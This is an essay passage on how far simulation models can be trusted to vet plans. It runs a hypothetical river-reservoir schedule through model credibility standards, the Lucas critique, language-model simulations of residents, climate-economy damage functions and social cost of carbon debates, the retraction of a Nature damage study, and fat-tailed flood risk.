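Engineers can reply that they only need a model that is good enough for the job, not a true one. Parker goes further and thinks that confirming the model itself is the wrong aim. Modellers usually know that their model is false, because they simplified it on purpose. If users treat a good match with data as support for the model in general, they may trust it on questions where the simplifications matter.

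Climate scientists already judge models by what they are used to estimate. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), some recent climate models would have raised estimates of future warming well above those from decades of earlier work. After further checks, scientists gave some models less weight or none when estimating warming, but didn't do so when estimating some other variables.

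Parker also discusses a case close to the river example. Haasnoot and colleagues built a fast, simplified model to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to 2100. They checked that, for past years, the model put the levels of important lakes on the correct side of the threshold for serious damage, and they compared it with more detailed models. They also changed the dikes in the model and asked experts and local stakeholders whether the resulting fall in flood damage was plausible. They could not test the runs directly because the runs covered several climate futures, at most one of which will happen.

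The team concluded that the model was adequate after answering yes to a series of questions but, as Parker points out, didn't explain why those answers together were sufficient. This is probably acceptable for screening and ranking policies, since people can still find a mistake before they build anything, but it would be a weak basis for final approval. Asking experts whether a result looks plausible also works least well for plans whose consequences would surprise them, and those plans most need vetting.

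Claiming that a model is adequate for a purpose is more modest than claiming that it is true, but it can be harder to support, because the model's successes at other tasks may not count as evidence. The most direct test of a vetting model would be to carry out a random sample of plans and see whether the model had judged them correctly, but nobody will do that with plans that might flood a town. The alternative is to test the model on similar cases and give the results less weight the more those cases differ from the real ones. Parker gives the example of a model of how radioactive material would spread from a reactor. If the available tests come from simple terrain and the reactor stands in complicated terrain, good results provide only weak support.

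When a model isn't adequate for prediction, Parker suggests considering whether it's adequate for something easier, such as showing what could happen. If such a model shows a credible way for the new schedule to flood a town, the operator has a good reason to refuse the schedule, but the operator has learned little if the model shows none.

### What credibility standards ask for

Some regulators and agencies have written rules requiring that a model be fit for its intended use. NASA (2024) has a standard for any model that supports a critical decision, defined as a decision that may significantly affect human safety or the success of a mission. The project team must record what the model is for, verify it, validate it and record its domain of validation, the range of inputs over which its results compare well with a reference. The reference can be the real system, a similar system or a more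 detailed simulation.

The domain of validation is the most useful idea here for vetting plans. If the team uses the model outside this domain, NASA requires a warning on the results stating which limit was exceeded, by how much and with what likely effect. For the river model, the domain would include the reservoir levels recorded in each season over the past thirty years. The new schedule holds the reservoirs at levels they have never had in October, so every result would need a warning.

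But NASA doesn't forbid using the model outside the domain, and its standard sets no minimum level of credibility. Each project sets its own thresholds and reports how far it met them. A project can meet the requirement to report uncertainty by stating that no estimate is available. This makes sense when the results go to an experienced engineer who can ask questions. But an automated vetting rule that uses only the damage figure would miss the warning, so someone has to build the warning into the rule. The simplest way is to let no plan pass on the basis of results from outside the domain.

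The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the guidance Pathmanathan was explaining, builds on the engineering standard ASME V&V 40. It ties the evidence needed to the risk, which depends on how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence and on how bad a wrong decision would be. Approving a reservoir schedule on simulation alone would rank high on both. The guidance covers models built from physical or other first principles but not those based purely on machine learning, so the maker of a learned world model can't claim the same credibility just by following the same steps.

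The original 2022 version of the European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles requires a manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence to list the scenarios in which it validated the simulator. These must cover as much as possible of the conditions the vehicle is meant to drive in. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, where possible by comparing different modelling approaches. It must then work out how much these uncertainties could change the results and leave a suitable safety margin. The approval authority may also run physical tests.

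The rules also require enough validation scenarios for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". This requirement writes the first premise into law, though tests inside the scope can support that premise but never fully establish it. The Commission also requires the manufacturer, after approval, to report serious crashes without delay and show every year that the vehicles' record on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. Such evidence would build up more slowly for the river than for a fleet of cars, which produces it every day, because the river has one wet season a year and decades may pass before a storm large enough to test the schedule.

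### When the plan changes the people

Even a model with a wide domain of validation can fail if the plan changes the system. The best-known argument for this comes from the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Large statistical models of the economy implied that governments could buy permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued that such models, however good at forecasting, "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about what a different policy would do. His argument runs as follows:

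1. A model predicts the next state of the economy from the current one: y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)). Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy and other outside influences, ε is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data.
2. To evaluate a new policy, economists put new values of x into the model and leave F and θ alone.
3. F and θ summarise people's decisions, such as how much to spend, invest or charge.
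4. People make those decisions partly on the basis of what they expect to happen.
5. Once people notice a new policy, they expect different things and decide differently, so F and θ change.
6. The simulation therefore combines the new policy with behaviour that belonged to the old one.

Lucas's simplest example is consumer spending. He takes Milton Friedman's theory that households spend a fixed share k of their long-run income, and that their actual income in any year also includes temporary gains and losses. An economist who plots spending against actual income will then find a slope of k × V/(V + T), where V is the variance of long-run income and T is the variance of the temporary part. With k = 0.9 and V four times as large as T, the slope is 0.72. If the government then starts paying unpredictable one-off rebates, an economist using the old slope would predict that households will spend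 72 cents of each extra dollar. According to the theory, they'll spend almost none of it, because their long-run income has barely changed. Once the rebates make T as large as V, economists who estimate the slope again will get 0.45. The old estimate was accurate only while income varied as it had before the rebates.

Lucas held that a model's success at forecasting is no evidence that it can evaluate policies. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting them for recent errors. If the model's parameters, θ, drift a little each quarter, a forecaster who keeps adjusting can predict the next quarter well, even though the uncertainty about the long run has no limit. The same could be true of a flood forecaster who corrects the model against the gauges every morning. Thirty years of accurate next-day forecasts would not show that the model can simulate a year under a new schedule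 without those corrections.

On the river, the relevant people are those who decide where to build. Suppose that under the old schedule the operator makes room for winter storms by releasing a lot of water each autumn. This floods the lowest fields one year in five and does $5 million of damage each time. A great flood comes one year in a hundred and does $200 million of damage. The average damage is therefore $3 million a year, with $1 million from small floods and $2 million from great ones. The new schedule keeps the water in the reservoirs, so the autumn floods stop, but great floods now come one year in eighty. The simulated average damage is $2.5 million a year, so the new schedule passes.

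After ten dry autumns, the low fields look like good building land. If new houses double the damage from a great flood to $400 million, the average rises to $5 million a year and the new schedule is clearly worse than the old one. An increase of just over 20% would be enough to make it worse. The flood model could predict the water perfectly and still wrongly pass the schedule, because its loss data come from a time when people avoided the fields that flooded.

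The numbers are invented, but people do build this way. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* combines records of thousands of US levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data. After levees were built, urban growth sped up more on the land they protected than in the surrounding area. The US Geological Survey describes a related effect from a study of flood maps covering more than 2,300 counties. New buildings cluster just outside the mapped high-risk zone, where building is cheaper and people assume they are safe.

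How much this matters depends on the time scale. Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so the old loss data might be good enough for one year's schedule but not for a permanent change. Keynesian economists questioned whether the effect was large enough to explain the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Past behaviour can be a misleading guide, but the error may be too small to change a decision.

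The obvious fix is to include people's response to the policy in the model. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a way to do this with existing models of the US economy. It assumes that people form their expectations rationally and lets those expectations adjust to the policy. On the flood plain, this assumption could make the predictions less accurate. Fully rational residents would know that great floods had become more likely and would build less near the river, but the levee evidence suggests that many people judge the danger by the small floods they no longer see.

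### Simulated residents

The operator could ask a language model to play the people involved instead of writing down a rule for how they respond. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered questions in the role of each person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, the simulated people gave the same answers as the real ones about 69% of the time. The real people repeated their answers two weeks later about 81% of the time, so the simulation matched their original answers about 85% as often as they did themselves.

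Vetting a policy is more like predicting the average result of an experiment. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 US survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the correlation was about as high for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have seen in its training data.

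*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) was much less encouraging about individuals. Across 19 studies, real people's answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of their simulated "twins". A simulator can get many answers right by giving the most common answer and still be poor at predicting how people differ.

The operator needs the total number of new houses, not a forecast for each family, so the results on averages matter more here. But a correlation of 0.85 doesn't show whether the simulator gets the size of the effects right. A simulator that doubled every effect would have a correlation of 1. In the river example, an error of about 20% in the damage from a great flood is enough to make the check pass a plan it should refuse. Survey experiments also measure what people say within minutes, whereas building on a flood plain takes years and involves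 developers, banks and local councils, who respond to each other.

Newer language models may do better. To test them, the operator could describe a real valley as it was before a levee went up, ask the simulated residents what they would do, and compare their answers with what people built. If the levee is old, the training data may include the outcome, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Using a new levee would avoid this problem, but the operator would have to wait ten years or more to see what people build.

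### Where the record is good evidence

Past accuracy is most convincing when the system is nearly closed, meaning that little outside it affects the outcome. A plan that only changes files in an isolated copy of a computer system meets this condition fairly well, because the simulator can run the same software as the real system and nobody outside reacts to the result. A reservoir's turbines are also reasonably close to a closed system, but a valley full of people isn't, because people react to what happens.

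Frequent feedback, as in model predictive control, makes a model's predictions safer to rely on if the operator can respond before harm occurs. A flood model may therefore be trustworthy enough for a two-day decision but not for a one-year approval.

For longer approvals, the operator needs to know how closely the plan resembles those already tried, and can check this before looking at the damage figure. For each day of each rollout, a program can compare the reservoir levels, soil moisture, season and releases with the historical record, and count how often the plan involves conditions that have never occurred. The program has to compare combinations of conditions, because the reservoirs may have been full in June and the soil soaked in October without both ever happening together. The comparison should also include the number of houses on the low ground.

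If the new schedule falls outside the record, the operator can move to it in steps, holding back a little more water each autumn and comparing the model's predictions with the gauge readings before the next increase. Each step stays close to conditions that the operator has seen and adds new ones to the record. The trial won't show how the schedule would perform in a storm that doesn't occur during that time, and people may start building on the drier fields after the first few steps. The operator would need to survey the flood plain every year, update the loss data and be willing to go back to the old schedule.

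## How climate-economy models turn outcomes into losses

Suppose the operator does all this, and the flood model now correctly predicts both the flooding and the new houses. The second premise can still fail if the equation that converts flooding into dollar losses measures harm on the wrong scale.

Much of the long dispute over integrated assessment models (IAMs) is about how they turn outcomes into losses. The US government has used these models to help decide whether regulations are worth their cost, and few other large decisions have relied so openly on simulated consequences.

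### From emissions to a price

The most widely used IAM is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version. It moves forward in five-year steps, and each step works like this:

1. Workers, capital and technology produce the world's output, which the model treats as a single good.
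2. Production causes emissions. Industrial carbon dioxide per dollar of output falls by 1.5% a year at first, and climate policy can cut emissions further.
3. Some of the carbon stays in the air. The share grows as total emissions rise, because land and oceans become less able to absorb more.
4. The carbon warms the planet, by about 3°C in the long run for each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.
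5. Warming destroys a share Ω of output, and cutting emissions uses up a share Λ. The world keeps (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) of what it would otherwise have produced.
6. People consume or invest what remains. The model converts consumption into welfare and adds it up over people and years, giving later years less weight.

Nordhaus designed DICE mainly to search for the policy with the highest total welfare, though it can also evaluate a policy chosen by someone else. The model predicts that current policies would lead to 3.6°C of warming by 2100 and a loss of 4.4% of that year's output. The best policy it finds would limit warming to 2.6°C and the loss to 2.3%.

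The social cost of carbon is the loss from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In principle, an economist can find it by running the model twice, the second time with an extra tonne, and summing the difference in consumption over all later years. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate it at $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 under current policies. A regulator can use this number to vet a rule. For example, a rule that costs $50 per tonne avoided would pass, because each tonne would have done $66 of damage.

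Most of that damage comes decades later, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $370 today at 1% a year and about $8 at 5%. With DICE-2023, the social cost of carbon is $485 at 1%, $176 at 2% and $32 at 5%. The $50 rule therefore passes at 2% and fails at 5%, even though the physics and damage equation are the same.

The usual formula for the discount rate is δ + ηg, where δ is how much less a person's welfare counts merely because that person lives later, η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for a δ of about zero and set η at 1. In 2008, Nordhaus chose δ and η to match market returns, setting them at 1.5% and 2, for a discount rate of about 5.5%. *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) recounts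 that Stern's analysis implied a social cost above $200 a tonne and Nordhaus's about $20 or less. No measurement of the climate could settle this disagreement, because the choice of δ depends on a view about what people owe to later generations. At these rates, discounting hardly matters for a one-year reservoir schedule, but it would for a new dam.

### Two damage functions that fit the same evidence

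The equation in step 5 is the damage function. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in the working paper of the same title, give it as Ω = 0.003467 × T², where T is warming in degrees Celsius since 1765. At 3°C the loss is 3.1% of output, which they built up from three parts:

- 1.6% comes from published estimates, which mostly leave out extreme events, social unrest and the loss of species.
- 1% comes from a study of tipping points in the climate system.
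- 0.5% is the authors' own judgement of what the other two parts miss.

The total is almost twice as high as in the 2016 version. Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on the equation because they fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4°C of warming and know of very little evidence for higher levels.

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, had already shown how much depends on the hotter range. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), Weitzman began with the function Nordhaus used in 2008, in which the share of consumption that survives is

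1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²).

He then added a term with a high power of temperature:

1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754).

The extra term is tiny at low temperatures and enormous at high ones. At 2°C it is about 0.0005, and at 6°C about 0.91. The formulas give these losses:

| Warming | DICE, 2008 version | Weitzman's alternative | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
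| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% | 50% |

The figures for 6 and 12°C in both DICE columns are extrapolations beyond the range the modellers recommend. Weitzman extrapolated the 2008 version in the same way to show what happens when an analyst applies a function fitted to mild warming to much higher temperatures. He cites a study finding that at 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill a person after about six hours of exposure. Under the 2008 function, the loss from 12°C of warming is about a quarter of consumption.

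Weitzman had no better evidence for his own curve. He decided that 6°C of warming should cut consumption by half and 12°C should cut it by 99%, then solved for the constants. He wrote that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations.

Economists can't tell from data on mild warming which curve is right. At 1.5°C, the 2008 function and Weitzman's alternative differ by less than one ten-thousandth of output, which is far too small to detect among recessions, wars and revisions to national accounts. Even at 3°C, they differ by less than a percentage point. The data could separate them clearly only once the world was already well on its way to the losses in dispute.

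The choice of damage function can still change whether a plan passes. Suppose a plan raises world output by 10% before damages and causes 6°C of warming. Under the 2008 function, output after damages is 1.10 × 0.92, or about 101% of what it would have been without the plan, so the plan passes. Under Weitzman's function, the figure is 55%, so the plan fails.

Weitzman's own example is more realistic. Some IAM studies recommended gradual policies that would let greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of about 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Using one plausible distribution for how strongly the climate responds, he calculated the chance that this concentration would eventually reduce consumption by more than half. The chance was about 0.1% with the quadratic function and about 19% with his alternative.

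In the same paper, he looked at losses that begin 150 years from now, discounted at 6% a year. With the quadratic function, 1,000 parts per million was essentially no worse than 400. A check that scores such different futures almost the same can't be expected to identify the bad one.

The river operator has the same problem on a smaller scale. The loss records probably come from floods of half a metre or a metre, which ruin carpets and kitchens. At three metres, houses come off their foundations and people drown on the upper floor. A curve fitted to the shallow floods could match every insurance claim and still give a badly wrong estimate of the losses from a three-metre flood, which is the kind the vetting rule exists to prevent.

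### What else the equation assumes

Whether warming reduces a single year's output or the growth rate matters as much as the exponent. DICE subtracts each year's damage from that year's output. Pindyck argues that warming is more likely to slow growth, because countries would divert money from research and new factories to sea walls and air conditioning. He cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years, which found that higher temperatures lowered growth rates. Because the loss compounds, cutting growth from 2% a year to 1.9% lowers output by only about 0.1% in the first year but by about 9% after a century.

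DICE also measures damage as a percentage of output, so a richer world can make up for warming by consuming more. Weitzman preferred a version in which extra consumption is a much weaker substitute for a stable climate. He says the choice can make a huge difference, but he kept the usual form in his main example to show that the results were fragile even with that form.

Finally, DICE combines losses across the whole world into one total. If a country that produces 1% of world output lost everything, the global loss would be 1%. Barrage and Nordhaus intend consumption to include health and the environment as well as market goods, but the broader total still doesn't show who bears the losses. If the low fields on the river belong to poor farmers and the turbines serve a rich city, a vetting rule that compares dollars will favour the city. Rittel and Webber's doubt about a single right scale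 applies here, since deciding how much a dollar matters to each person is a political choice.

### Pindyck's case against the models

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks these faults make IAMs "close to useless" for analysing policy. His main complaint is about the damage function. Modellers can at least draw on physics for the climate's response to carbon dioxide, but no economic theory gives the shape of the damage function, and nobody has observed an economy in the 20 or 50 years after 5°C of warming. Modellers therefore pick a convenient formula and choose constants that give small losses for small amounts of warming.

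He also found that some of the supporting evidence was circular. Nordhaus had justified his 2008 numbers partly by citing a report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which put losses at 1 to 5% of output for 4°C of warming. The panel had taken that range from a survey of IAMs.

When the constants are uncertain, modelers can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model many times with the unknown numbers drawn at random from chosen probability distributions. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) argues that this gains nothing if nobody knows the right distributions or even the right equation.

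The 2008 damage function shows why. If an economist lets its coefficient vary by half in either direction, losses at 6°C range from about 4% to about 11%. A million runs would fill in this range, but none would come near 50%, because every run uses a quadratic. To reach 50% at 6°C, the coefficient would have to be almost twelve times larger, which would imply a 20% loss at 3°C, and few modellers would include that. The simulation measures uncertainty about the coefficient but leaves out structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the equation itself.

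The resulting range seems to reflect honestly how little is known, and this appearance worries Pindyck most. He writes that IAMs create an illusory perception of precision, and that officials who see a large computer model may take its output for science. He compares IAMs with the 1970s "Limits to Growth" models, which forecast economic collapse as resources ran out. In his view, those models left out basic economics, such as rising prices that push people to find substitutes, but gained public trust partly because they ran on a computer.

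A modeller can also choose inputs to get a preferred answer. Pindyck quotes a colleague who said, "I can make a model tie my shoe laces." Changing the discount rate alone can move the social cost of carbon from a few dollars to several hundred. Whoever proposes a plan must therefore have no influence over the loss function used to vet it. If the power company could choose how flood damage grows with depth, it could get almost any schedule approved.

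Pindyck proposes asking experts directly about catastrophes. In his example, they estimate that with no action on emissions, there is a 20% chance that output will be 10% lower in 50 years, a 10% chance that it will be 30% lower, and a 5% chance that it will be 50% lower. The expected loss is 2 + 3 + 2.5, or 7.5% of output. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the emissions cuts needed gives a rough social cost of carbon.

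This is easy to follow and puts the worst outcomes first, but it replaces one set of guesses with another. It also gives no way to compare two similar plans. An expert might have a useful opinion on whether dam failures are a serious risk in a valley, but probably can't say whether holding back 3% more water in October raises that risk by a tenth or doubles it. The operator needs some kind of model to answer that.

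### The modellers' replies

Pindyck fairly sets out the replies he expects from defenders of IAMs, who include the economists Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant. They can say that all models simplify, and that experts who give an opinion without a model are relying on one in their heads. Writing the model down lets other people criticise it, which Dalrymple and colleagues also see as an advantage of an explicit world model.

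They are right about this. Weitzman could show that the quadratic function makes 12°C of warming look survivable because Nordhaus had published the equation. Nobody could have checked a panel's hunch that way. But a published assumption protects people only if someone examines it before the decision. The half-percent that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgement isn't visible in the $66 figure that an official receives or a program compares with a threshold.

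Barrage and Nordhaus defend their model on narrower grounds, saying that a model need not copy reality in detail and that a simple one is good for showing the long-run trade-off between consumption now and later. In the working paper they add that their scenarios stay between 1 and 4°C for the first hundred years, where the damage function has some support. This is a good defence of the central forecast, but it doesn't cover the chance that the climate responds more strongly than expected. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns cases where such chances dominate the calculation.

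Barrage and Nordhaus also report that different models give similar results at the same discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) presents GIVE, a newer model with updated damage functions, which gives $185 a tonne at a 2% rate. DICE-2023 gives $176 at the same rate. Barrage and Nordhaus find this agreement surprising and reassuring. Pindyck had noticed the same pattern in older models but concluded that the discount rate almost entirely determines the result and the model is "almost a distraction". The modellers read much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked from separate data.

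GIVE's estimates of the social cost of carbon vary widely around the average, with a 5–95% range of $44 to $413. When Barrage and Nordhaus used another published damage estimate, three times as high as their own, the social cost of carbon in DICE came to $124.

This matters because the plans being compared can be very close. In DICE-2023, the policy the model ranks first allows 2.6°C of warming and raises the present value of the world's consumption by $120 trillion compared with current policies. A policy that holds warming to 2°C raises it by $107 trillion. The difference is about 0.2% of the present value of consumption, and with the higher damage estimate or a 2% discount rate, the 2°C target passes the cost-benefit test. Both policies clearly beat current policies, and that result is much less sensitive to the damage function. The ranking between the two is falsely precise, because the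 model computes the difference to many digits even though its damage coefficient was doubled within seven years.

The strongest reply to Pindyck is that newer damage functions are estimated from data. Economists now have temperature and income records for many regions within countries, and can estimate how output changed in unusually hot years. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner use data from 1,659 regions in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a working paper they updated in November 2026. They found that many projections apply the same warming to every season, although summers in some places will warm faster than winters. Correcting this lowers projected annual growth at mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points, about 16% more damage than the simpler method gives.

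"Made up" is therefore too harsh for the best current estimates of moderate warming, but Pindyck's point about range still holds. These studies measure how economies respond to unexpected weather, not to decades in a climate nobody has lived in. People can adapt to a permanent change, making the true loss smaller, or ecosystems and governments could fail in ways no single hot summer reveals, making it larger. A January 2026 review by Chang, Mi and colleagues, *Assessing socioeconomic risks of climate change through integrated modelling*, still lists putting a money value on damage, long-term effects and the treatment of uncertainty among the field's main problems.

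### What governments did with the number

A US government working group ran three IAMs, including DICE, to set a figure for use in regulation. Its central value was $21 a tonne in 2010, and later updates raised it to $33 and then $39. By 2022 the official figure was $51, and the GIVE estimate was 3.6 times as high. Some of the increase is due to inflation, and the cost of an extra tonne rises over time as carbon builds up, but much of the increase came from changes in the models and the discount rate. The group used a middle discount rate of 3% because all its members could accept it, and according to Pindyck they never claimed it was correct.

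A rule that costs $100 for each tonne of emissions it avoids would have failed under every one of those official figures but passed comfortably under GIVE. Despite his criticism, Pindyck thought there was a case for a carbon tax at the group's figure as a rough starting point, because it would establish that emissions have a cost, and governments could adjust it later.

Politics can change the social cost of carbon faster than research does. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14154 disbanded the working group and withdrew its guidance. Some states have kept the idea. *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026) reported in October that the Virginia governor's new energy plan includes language about it.

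### A damage estimate that failed

The data-based approach also had a public failure. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They estimated how temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth in regions around the world, then projected those effects forward. They concluded that by the middle of the century, incomes would be 19% lower than without further climate change (likely range 11–29%), with annual damage of $38 trillion.

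The paper spread quickly, and Retraction Watch (2025) counted more than 300,000 views and 168 citations. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors had just based new estimates of climate damage on it when the paper's credibility came into question.

In one of two critiques *Nature* published in August 2025, the economists Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang noted that the paper projected a 62% fall in world output by 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. When they left out Uzbekistan, the result came close to those estimates.

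PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the error came from the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999. They were taken from a different source than the later figures and converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices, so the economy seemed to jump between 1999 and 2000. Regressions of this kind usually minimise squared errors, which gives extreme values a lot of influence, so a false jump in a small economy could change the estimate for the whole world.

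The second critique, by Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, was about the uncertainty range. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. The paper had not properly accounted for this, which made its range too narrow. Schötz argued that after correcting for this, the results were no longer statistically significant.

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz broadly accepted the criticisms. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned two data sources, added a control for trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 kilometres of each other. The estimated loss at mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. According to *Nature*'s retraction notice, the probability that damage would differ between emissions scenarios by 2050 fell from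 99% to 90%.

The dollar figure fell further, from $38 trillion to $32 trillion. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) attributes the drop to the new analysis putting more of the loss on poorer regions, where the same percentage of income is fewer dollars. An official who saw only the dollar total would have taken the drop for good news, even though the burden on the poor had increased.

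*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction. In a statement to Retraction Watch, PIK (2025) said the authors stand by their qualitative conclusions, which they consider consistent with other research: climate change does substantial economic harm, the harm outweighs the cost of ambitious emissions cuts, and it falls hardest on poor countries that contributed least to climate change. In the revised analysis, damage at mid-century is about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times in the original.

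Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors answered that they had also tested a 1,000-kilometre limit and grouping by country. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit a new version for peer review, but they gave no date. A year later, the new version does not appear to have come out in a journal.

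The central estimate held up better than the stated likely range, which a cautious vetting rule would use. Suppose a government is considering a plan that costs 8% of income and would prevent all of this damage. If it approves the plan only when the damage prevented exceeds the cost even at the low end of the likely range, the plan passes with a low end of 11% but fails with one of 6%.

The case also supports the modellers' argument for working openly. Outside economists found the fault by rerunning the analysis without one country, which they couldn't have done with an expert's private opinion. But peer reviewers had missed the fault, and the critiques came nearly sixteen months after publication. By then, the reservoir operator, who has to approve a schedule before the wet season, would have acted on the wrong number.

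### Setting the limit in physical units

The operator can avoid some of these problems with a physical limit, like the flood specification in the guaranteed safe AI example. For instance, the operator could reject the schedule if the river comes within half a metre of the top of any town's levee in more than 1 in 1,000 simulated years. The operator can apply this rule without pricing houses, choosing a discount rate or estimating how damage grows at three metres. The rule also sets the same limit for poor towns as for rich ones.

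The 2°C target is a rule of this kind. Barrage and Nordhaus point out that a firm temperature limit is equivalent to a damage function that turns sharply upwards at the limit. Setting the limit therefore still requires a judgement about harm, but people can debate a temperature limit more easily than an exponent of 6.754. In DICE, the 2°C limit costs about 0.2% of the present value of consumption compared with the model's optimal policy, which is cheap if the damage function understates the harm from high temperatures, as Weitzman's work suggests it could.

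A physical limit can also be too strict to use. When Barrage and Nordhaus limited warming to 1.5°C, emissions had to fall almost to zero within five years, and they classed the scenario as infeasible. If every schedule, including the current one, brings the river too close to some levee, the operator has to decide which town will bear more risk, which requires some way to compare the towns' losses.

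## Rare disasters and what clean simulations can show

The third premise is that severe storms occur in the simulation about as often as they do in reality. Otherwise, a limit on how often the river may come close to a levee is not useful. The premise fails if the simulated weather contains too few extremes. Even if the simulated weather is accurate, the operator can miss the extremes by running too few rollouts.

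### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution (the bell curve), probability falls exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme. In a fat tail, such as that of the Pareto distribution, it falls only as a power of the outcome. Under a Pareto distribution with minimum m and index α, the probability of a loss above x is (m/x)^α. With an index of 2, a loss above 2x is a quarter as likely as a loss above x, however large x is. Under a normal distribution, an outcome more than six standard deviations above the average is over a million times rarer than one more than three above it.

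Two distributions can give similar probabilities for ordinary outcomes but very different ones for extreme outcomes. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted a Pareto and a normal distribution to the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both gave a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. But the Pareto distribution gave a 1.4% chance of more than 10°C, about 20,000 times the normal distribution's figure of less than one in a million. Later research has narrowed the uncertainty about high warming, but the choice of distribution can matter just as much for floods.

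Choosing the wrong probability distribution can lead an analyst to underestimate the risk of extreme hurricane damage. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) report that the best-fitting normal distribution for US hurricanes gives a 1% chance of damage above $31.1 billion. Three of the last 71 storms in the data exceeded that figure, about four times as many as the distribution predicts.

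Past records are also a poor guide to the next disaster when the tail is fat. The most intense hurricane on record, measured by central air pressure, beat the previous record by only 1.1%, which suggests a thin tail. The gaps in damage are much larger. The second most damaging hurricane since 1980 did 44% more damage than the third, after adjustment for growth in wealth and population. The operator can check flood losses for the same pattern by taking all floods that did more than $10 million of damage and calculating how far their damage exceeded $10 million on average. If this average excess keeps growing as the threshold rises to $50 million and $100 million, the losses probably have a fat tail.

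A fat tail can make the average over many rollouts badly misleading. Suppose each rollout of a schedule produces one flood, with losses that follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and an index α of 1.1. The true average loss is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, or $11 million. But an operator who averages 1,000 rollouts will typically get about $6 million, and will get less than $11 million about nine times in ten. Otherwise, the sample includes an extremely large flood and the average is too high, sometimes by a huge amount. An operator who rejects any schedule with a simulated average loss above $8 million would therefore usually accept this one.

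The shortfall occurs because the largest one in 1,000 floods account for 53% of the expected loss. Even floods rarer than one in a million account for 28%, so a million rollouts would not fully solve the problem. An index of 1.1 is an extreme case, but Conte and Kelly report that US hurricane damage has a tail so fat that its estimated variance is infinite, which implies an index of 2 or less. Real damage has an upper limit, so the infinite estimate means only that the data contain few or no storms near that limit. Averages of such losses still converge slowly.

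### The dismal theorem

A thin-tailed model can produce fat-tailed predictions when the spread of its outcomes is uncertain. Suppose hydrologists know a river's average winter peak but have to estimate the standard deviation from 30 winters. If they treat their estimate as exact, a normal distribution gives a peak five standard deviations above average a chance of 1 in 3.5 million. Using a standard statistical method to allow for error in the estimate raises that chance roughly 40-fold, to about 1 in 85,000.

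Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, built his "dismal theorem" on this effect. In its simplest version, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. Its logarithm is Y = μ + sZ, where μ is a known average, Z is a normally distributed shock and s is a scale parameter that sets how widely outcomes vary.
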